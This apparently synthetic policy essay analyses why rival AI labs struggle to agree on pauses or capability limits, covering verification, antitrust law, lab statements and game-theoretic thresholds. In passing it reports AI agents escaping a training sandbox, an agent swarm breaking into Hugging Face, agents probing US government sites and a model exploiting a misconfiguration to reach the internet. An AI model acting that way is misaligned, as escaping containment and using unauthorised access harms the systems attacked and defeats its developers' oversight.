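# Verification and mutual distrust as obstacles to safety agreements among rival AI labs

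## The agreements in question and the obstacles to them

In a safety agreement, rival AI companies promise to limit, delay or safeguard AI development on shared terms. The most important parties are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX compete with them. Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of the three best-known labs (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis) each published a long statement on regulating frontier AI. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) called their prescriptions remarkably similar.

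In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Pacing means slowing the rate at which models become more capable without halting development. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By early December there were many proposals and a few unilateral steps by individual labs, but no common limit.

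### How a lab makes a model

The first stage is pretraining. The lab uses a large number of chips to process a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts which fragment of text comes next. Compute is the computing power this takes, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. A training run is one continuous process of building or improving a model on a set of chips. The amounts of compute are very large, though smaller than many outsiders assume. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations each, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press.

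Labs track the progress of pretraining by the model's loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely fragments.

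Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and further training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant, and that the pretraining loss does not depend on it. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference to capability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

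A lab can use a finished model internally, for instance to write code or help with research, and release it to customers later or never. Internal use matters because of what the labs call recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. A lab that got close to that point could pull ahead of its rivals without releasing anything.

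### What the labs might agree on

The least demanding agreements cover shared standards, such as common tests for dangerous abilities or a common minimum of safeguards, the measures that keep a model from being misused, being stolen or acting against its developer's intentions. Similar agreements cover incident reporting, in which labs would tell one another about accidents and near misses so that others can avoid repeating them. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for both common measurements and reporting protocols. Joint testing has a small precedent from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models.

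Delayed release would require more of labs. They would hold back finished models for a set time or until the models passed certain tests. They would lose revenue but could still use the models internally, which is a serious gap if the main worry is AI that speeds up AI research.

A capability limit applies earlier, during development itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. According to Kaplan, each lab would adopt the limits individually. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and asked labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. In American law, it can matter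 a great deal whether labs adopt the same limit separately or promise it to one another. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei hoped that leading labs could set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

Labs could also agree to a joint pause, in which they stop some part of their work together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose the most developed version, which Felstead (2025) describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. The developers then investigate and add precautions, and everyone resumes once certain safety thresholds are met. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange this: each lab pauses voluntarily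 under public pressure, the labs sign a contract with one another, each lab signs separately with the same outside auditor, or the law requires the pause.

### Four obstacles that people run together

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could threaten human existence, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training runs for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow. That may well be right, but the labs would have behaved the same way if their lawyers had forbidden a pause or if they had not wanted one. The letter's failure alone therefore cannot show which obstacle prevented a pause, and each would need a quite different remedy.

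**A lab may be unable to see what its rivals do.** On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published measurements for three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public model. Suppose the labs had agreed in July on a capability limit and the August model had crossed it. Rivals might not have discovered this defection (breaking an agreement while others keep it) for three months or more, and then only because Anthropic chose to publish. The delay between a defection and its discovery is called the detection lag. The remedy is verification, which means finding out whether a rival is keeping an agreement without relying on its word.

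**A lab may see a breach and be unable to punish it.** *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say in their proposal who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. If a lab publicly announced that it had passed the agreed limit, the other labs would know without an inspection, but they could only stay put and lose ground or pass the limit as well.

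**A lab may be afraid of antitrust law.** When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. This is a guess, and a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well. Still, the fear has a basis in antitrust statute.

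Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They ordinarily condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. A joint pause is in form a promise among competitors to stop developing and selling certain products for a time, so a court might well treat it as a restriction of output. Arguing that the pause serves safety may not help even under the rule of reason, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's defence that price competition would endanger the public. The legal risk depends heavily on the form of the pause. A lab that pauses by its own decision does not breach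 section 1, because it has made no agreement. A direct contract between labs carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, and obeying a law that requires a pause is no offence. Felstead observes that the parts of a pause that would make it hold (commitments, notices, verification, consequences for defection) also prove that an agreement exists.

Some dispute that antitrust law is holding the labs back. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's request for one as a ruse.

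**Finally, a lab may not want to slow down.** Karpf (2026) argues this about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, winning the race. It was also preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's argument is about motive and doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its rivals really stopped. Some evidence points the other way, though it concerns another lab and rests on that lab's own account. After an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September. According to Constantin, the company said this hurt it against competitors.

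A lab that seems unwilling to slow down may hold one of two attitudes. Some labs refuse to slow down alone but would do so if their rivals did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents this as the common view among the industry's leaders. Other labs would keep going even if every rival verifiably stopped, because they expect to win or think the danger is small. Only this second group is unwilling in the sense used here, since better verification might bring the first group into an agreement but would not sway the second. Governments can also be unwilling. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles, along with profit and competition at home and abroad.

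### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Well before the public appeals of 2026, the academic literature described labs that would slow down if others did. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could push companies to spend less on safety than they would like. Testing a system and delaying it when the tests go badly take time and money. If one company cuts that spending to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. They may all end up in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

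From a simple table of payoffs for two companies, Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust.** Each company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate.
- **Shared upside.** Both expect to gain a lot if both cooperate.
- **Low exposure.** A company that cooperates loses little if the other does not.
- **Low advantage.** A company gains little by defecting while the other cooperates.
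- **Shared downside.** Both expect to do badly if both defect.

The factors reinforce one another. A company that has less to gain from cheating is easier to trust, and a company that trusts its rival expects more from cooperating. But if one company visibly loses trust in its rival, the rival may lose trust too. A close race makes cooperation harder, because a small gain in speed may decide who leads. Outside penalties can help by reducing the advantage of defecting. Askell and colleagues compare two US programmes of industry self-regulation, the nuclear operators' Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. The nuclear programme has the better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

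How far this analysis applies to the labs of 2026 depends on its assumptions. It assumes that getting there first is worth at least a moderate amount, though the paper concedes that latecomers in many industries do better than pioneers. It also assumes that companies choose only once, which probably makes the outlook too gloomy, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and retaliate against racing. More importantly, it assumes that every company would prefer that all of them hold back than that all of them race. A lab that would rather race whatever the others do has no collective action problem to solve, and trusting its rivals more would not change its choice.

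Askell and colleagues also point to a simplification in their model that matters to anyone drafting an agreement. The model assumes that companies choose whether to cooperate or defect. In practice, a company might defect without meaning to because it fails to foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety. Its rivals might be unable to tell whether it had broken the agreement, because there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it.

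A lab may doubt a rival's honesty, suspecting that it has announced a pause but is training in secret. It may also doubt the rival's competence, believing the announcement but expecting the safeguards to fail. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox shows how this second kind of doubt can arise without any accusation of bad faith. Felstead remarks that each lab might think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it had better keep going, even if nobody is lying. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes both competence and intent in its account of the risk, which depends, among other things, on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

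Evidence that answers one doubt may not help with the other. A count of the chips a rival is running might expose a false claim to have paused, but it cannot show whether the rival's safeguards work. If a lab mistakes an honest accident for cheating and retaliates, it can set off the downward spiral of trust that Askell and colleagues describe, which is why they see some value in a degree of forgiveness. But a lab that cheats on purpose can take advantage of forgiveness by claiming an accident. An agreement would need to settle beforehand how many such accidents the other parties must tolerate before they may treat the next one as a breach.

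## Weighing the reasons lab leaders give for not pausing

Lab leaders have given six main reasons for not pausing: their rivals would not stop, China would not stop, nobody could check who had stopped, the law forbids labs to agree on a pause, the labs would waste the time, and the benefits of AI are too great to delay. Good verification would weaken the first three objections but not the others. The leaders' statements are therefore evidence of how far distrust is an obstacle to a pause, though the leaders have a lot of money at stake in how the public responds to those statements.

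### Six reasons and who has given them

The objection that a pause would waste time applied in 2023 but, by Amodei's account, no longer does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good answer to what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world, and they were not capable of much deception or of cyberattacks. Slowing down to work on their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks today's models are quite different, because researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

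Lab leaders still cite rivals as an obstacle to pausing. In September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could perhaps coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs, but that competitors might refuse. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of the meeting. *What's Happening Now* reports second-hand that Hassabis, at Google DeepMind, had earlier been open to a pause if it applied to everyone. Meta AI's chief scientist signed the employees' letter on pacing in July, but that signature does not commit Meta.

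China is central to Amodei's case. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The concern about China is a better argument against a full stop than against a slowdown. Amodei more or less concedes this in the November essay. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. With a lead of a year, say, American labs could all delay by a few months without any Chinese promise, but an open-ended halt would use up the lead.

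President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports both the remark and an agreement between the two presidents to share information on AI dangers.

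Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, which is a much weaker claim than saying the law forbids a pause.

The remaining reason is that a pause would delay AI's benefits, which verification cannot change. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But the benefits are probably not decisive for him. If he would support a verified freeze that included China, something else must be keeping him from a pause now. This inference takes his December remark at face value, though he is unlikely to have to honour it soon.

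### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

The fullest statement of what a lab would want from its rivals came on 4 June 2026, when the company published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The report's subject is recursive self-improvement. Its authors estimate that the length of task a model can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. They also report that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though they warn that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. From this they argue that the world should have some way to slow or pause development, on these conditions:

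- Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agree to stop under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) quotes the report. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) adds that the countries that matter most are the US and China, and that the labs would have to stop at the same time.
- Each lab can verify that the others have really stopped, a condition that Quartz (2026) reports.
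- The parties settle what would trigger the pause, what would lift it, and who would oversee it, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*.

Quartz quotes Anthropic on why verification is hard: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." The inputs are general-purpose, and a lab that quietly continued while the others paused could take the lead. If the four-month doubling continued, a lab that trained undetected for four months would have models able to handle tasks twice as long as its rivals' models could, which would be enough to decide the race.

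Anthropic cited arms control as a precedent and offered the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Jack Clark, one of its founders, argued that even bitter rivals had managed to limit nuclear weapons. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found the proposal short on specifics, and an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations described it as an extremely complex process of arms control.

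These conditions are vague, and anyone drafting an agreement from them would have to settle what they mean. They leave open how many labs count as "multiple" and how close to the frontier a lab must be for its absence to release the others. They also leave open whether each lab must be certain that its rivals have stopped, or whether a good chance of catching one that hasn't is enough. Until someone settles these questions, Anthropic can hardly be in breach, and its offer commits it to very little.

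Anthropic also explained why it would not pause first. It said a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which lab was ahead, and that a badly coordinated slowdown could backfire if less careful developers carried on. Willison (2026) reproduces a counterargument from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who proposed that the lab with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while letting everyone else use it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and no lab would gain a dangerous advantage in power. He complained that Anthropic had done the reverse.

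Howard does not want a slowdown. He was testing whether Anthropic meant what it said, and the test is fair because the leading lab could do what he proposed without inspecting anybody. As a plan, though, it is weak. Rivals could use the borrowed model to overtake the leader, and the duty of restraint would then pass to a new leader that had never accepted it. So even Howard's rule depends on other labs following it.

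### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

By September Amodei no longer wanted to wait for a global agreement before slowing down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

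Under the plan that Amodei proposed, companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. It has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
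3. The US and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, but it did not promise to slow development on the same terms. The plan therefore sets up verification before there is a slowdown to verify, which makes sense if distrust is the main obstacle. It also postpones the slowdown, which is the expensive part, until other labs agree.

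In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. With a law, labs would not have to rely on their competitors' promises, at least within one country. He still wanted the US government to seek coordination with China without loosening export controls, and he praised a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents.

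Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, according to Karpf. Altman gave a fuller answer on 30 November in an essay with Greg Brockman. They proposed that limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and they said every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin reports that they argued shared rules are needed so that cautious labs do not fall behind. They favoured perplexity as the measure and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where to set it.

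Each company's proposal happens to suit its own position. Amodei wants to limit the *rate* of progress, which tends to preserve the existing order and so favors whoever leads. In the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was ahead by most accounts, OpenAI was proposing limits on the *level* of capability, which would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. There are decent safety arguments for both designs, and Amodei's second essay allows for more than one kind of limit. Still, each lab will notice which design disadvantages it less, and a negotiator should expect the labs to express this disagreement in technical language.

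### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Both companies' own rules also take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards required for different dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI revised it to reserve the right to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, to ensure it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

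Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. It dropped its promise to hold back unilaterally whenever its safeguards lagged, and it tied delays in development largely to whether it was leading the race. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were advancing rapidly.

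These clauses are better evidence than an interview because the companies published them knowing critics would call them loopholes, and because staff can cite them when a real decision comes. They support the view that rivals' conduct matters to the labs, but they also give a lab a respectable way to continue if it wants to.

The knowledge each clause requires is more troubling. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which everyone can see, but Anthropic's depends on which lab is ahead, and a lab cannot easily know that when its competitors keep their best models to themselves. If three labs each overestimated the others' hidden models, each could conclude in good faith that it was not the leader and need not delay.

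### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026, although no rival had promised to do the same. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

The summer halt was the result of the break-in at Hugging Face in July and a finding on 7 August about Astra, OpenAI's then-unreleased model. The finding was that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that a model at this level can find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems on its own.

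OpenAI describes the halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August, and it gave no start date.

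Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued during the pause. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra.

The September halt covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and Condon reported the two together. OpenAI later attributed the halt to another incident, in which an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited access to the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, after tightening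 its security and barring internet access during frontier training. During the halt, on 28 September, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

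A frontier lab can therefore stop without waiting for the others, which counts against the claim that competition makes all unilateral restraint impossible. But both halts were short and partial, and in each case OpenAI was repairing faults in its own systems that had already embarrassed it. Holding back a working model for six months because it had reached an agreed limit, while competitors trained better ones, would be a much greater sacrifice. OpenAI's conduct gives little reason to think it would do this alone.

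The halts also illustrate the problem of verification, because they were so hard to see from outside. When OpenAI announced the summer slowdown, it did not reply to questions about when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival that had paused in sympathy and relied on OpenAI's public statements might have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. No agreement required OpenAI to tell anyone sooner, and a real one could require notice within a day. But if rivals could not check the notice, they would not know whether to believe it, even if it came from an honest lab.

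Such a lab also struggles to get credit for its restraint. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, collected sceptical comments from the Chinese internet in August. Some asked what evidence outsiders could see that OpenAI had met its own safety requirements. One wondered whether "safety" might become the standard excuse for any training run that went badly, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run.

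### How much weight the statements can bear

A statement is good evidence of a lab's intentions if the lab probably would not have made it had it intended something else. "We would pause if everyone else did" is weak evidence by this standard. Suppose that 95 in 100 leaders who would really pause say it, and so do 90 in 100 who would not. Hearing it multiplies the odds that the speaker is sincere by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Now suppose that 60 in 100 sincere leaders would halt a major training run after an accident, compared with 20 in 100 insincere ones. Seeing a leader do this triples the odds. These figures are invented, but statements that are easy to make and actions that require sacrifice probably do differ in strength as evidence by roughly this much.

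It therefore helps to ask what the speaker gave up. OpenAI says that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" and that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing it covers. Outside figures are less impressive. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Liu puts the company's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, so even the upper estimate is about 0.2 per cent of that. The estimate leaves out lost training time, which was surely the larger loss but which OpenAI has not quantified. The company was also short of computing capacity in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab in that position may give up less by pausing if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

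It also helps to know who gains from a lab's decision. Liu notes that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, and that its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in revenue. One commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* concluded that the halt was a cover story for weak finances. This is possible but unproven, and it fits badly with what OpenAI published, because a company looking for a flattering excuse would be unlikely to choose one that reminded everyone of its agents breaking into another firm. Altman's answer was that getting safety right is "more important than any company's momentum".

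Musk's signature on the 2023 open letter also deserves less weight. The proposed pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and Musk had little to lose from it because he was about to start a rival lab that would begin behind OpenAI.

Anthropic has attracted the same suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June report. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it is secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei is not worried enough to delay the listing. Karpf adds that the three-step plan would require competitors to adopt testing practices Anthropic already has.

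Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also argues that being ahead lets a careful company move the others towards better practices, although he admits that it speeds up the field. Mowshowitz partly agrees, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced by circumstances. He also doubts that leading by example is worth much if it requires racing towards superintelligence.

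Amodei's positions since Karpf wrote count somewhat in his favor. In November he opposed using a federal law to stop states from regulating frontier AI more strictly, and he said that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that only wanted rules to burden its competitors would have asked for that protection. But the bill he was discussing did not yet exist, so Anthropic has lost nothing so far by his taking these positions.

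It also matters when a leader gives a reason. Amodei explained in 2026, after it was clear that no lab had paused, why a pause had made little sense in 2023. His explanation may be honest, but people are good at finding reasons for what they have already done, so what he said in 2023 would be stronger evidence. The timing is less clear for OpenAI's summer halt. Altman told a podcast on 28 July that the company might need to pace its development, and Forkast presents the halt three weeks later as something more concrete. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began, so Altman may have been signaling a decision still to come or preparing the public for one already made.

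Anthropic's conditions are more useful because it stated them before anyone had offered to meet them, but they have not yet been properly tested. In August, days before OpenAI announced its halt, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down, citing a 186-page risk report. It did not change course when OpenAI stopped. This broke no promise, because an unverified two-week pause by one American lab fell far short of what Anthropic had asked for. To find out whether Anthropic meant what it said, a rival would have to offer a pause that Anthropic could verify.

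## Working out when a lab would keep its word

How good verification would have to be depends on what a lab could gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to roughly estimate the standard required. The payoffs used here are illustrative, and no real lab could state its own so precisely, but the formulas work for any payoffs.

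### Two games

Suppose two labs each decide once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one lab's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The lab races** | 5 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the lab gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the lab gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The lab therefore does better by racing, whatever it believes about its rival, and both labs end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Verification alone doesn't change this, because a lab that knew its rival had stopped would still prefer 5 to 4. It would hold back only if racing also brought a penalty of more than 1.

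The game changes if a lab's payoff from racing alone is 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the lab fears losing control of what it would build. With the other payoffs unchanged, this is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

| Assurance game | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The lab races** | 3 | 2 |

The lab's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Call that probability x. Holding back is worth 4x on average, and racing is worth 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x, so holding back is better when x is above two thirds. A lab that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back races, and one that is 70 per cent sure holds back, even though they have the same preferences. In this game, verification could be enough to make a lab hold back, by slightly raising its confidence in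 its rival.

The two-thirds comes from comparing two mistakes. If the lab trusts a rival that then races, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. If it races against a rival that would have kept its word, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, so the more a lab loses by racing needlessly, the less trust it needs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about states racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), relies on this relationship. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, at least on the reading of the table that fits the text. The threshold is then one ninth. The paper concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

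### Which game the labs are playing

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ties whether a lab would keep its word to the chance of catastrophe, h. A lab that builds superintelligence alone gains W if things go well and loses D if they go catastrophically wrong. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − h)W − hD. If h is greater than W/(W + D), this value is negative and the race is an assurance game. That threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

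How bad it would be to lose the race affects how much trust a lab needs, but not the crossover. Take the post's simplest case, in which losing is as bad as winning is good and two racing labs have even odds. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a lab that puts the risk at 11 per cent is just inside the assurance game, and it would have to be about 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it put the risk at 20 per cent, it would need to be only 44 per cent sure. A lab near the crossover therefore needs very good verification even though it would prefer that everyone stopped.

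*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It scores each country by its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, on the grounds that defeat by a stronger opponent is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a prospective one. Under this scoring, which has no term for a disaster that hits both sides, a country that pauses alone always loses ground. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes such a term and lets the winner's advantage vary from 0 to 1. In its model, a country that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if disaster scores zero, racing is worth at most 0.85. With even odds of winning, a country would then have no reason to race against one that pauses unless the winner's advantage exceeded 0.3.

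The disagreement is thus about what leaders fear more, and their public statements fit the assurance game better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Hassabis and Amodei both said at Davos in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. But such statements are easy to make, and they don't address the case of a lab that thinks itself more careful than its rivals. With catastrophe again nine times as bad as winning is good, suppose such a lab puts the risk at 5 per cent if it builds and 20 per cent if its rival does. It would then expect to gain from building alone, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma, however sincerely it worries about the race. Proof that its rival had stopped would not persuade it to stop, but losing confidence in its own safeguards might.

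### The chance of detection that deters cheating

An agreement would run for months or years, which gives a lab something to lose. Repetition, as Askell and colleagues note, can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. How much detection this takes depends on five quantities:

- c, a lab's monthly payoff while everyone keeps the agreement;
- t, its monthly payoff while it cheats unseen;
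- p, its monthly payoff after the agreement has collapsed for good;
- d, the discount factor, which is how much a payoff of 1 next month is worth today;
- q, the chance each month that the others detect the cheating.

A lab that cheats for one month gains t − c straight away. With probability q the others find out, and from the next month the lab gets p instead of c for ever. A loss of c − p every month, starting next month, is worth d(c − p)/(1 − d) today. Cheating does not pay if q times this loss is at least as large as the gain, which means that

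q ≥ (1 − d)(t − c) / (d(c − p)).

Cheating for longer doesn't change the result, because a lab that hasn't been caught faces the same gain and the same risk the next month.

Suppose c = 3, t = 5 and p = 1. A patient lab with d = 0.95 keeps its word if the monthly chance of detection is at least about 5 per cent. This threshold is low, since at that rate cheating would go unnoticed for about 19 months on average. With d = 0.8, the threshold rises to 25 per cent.

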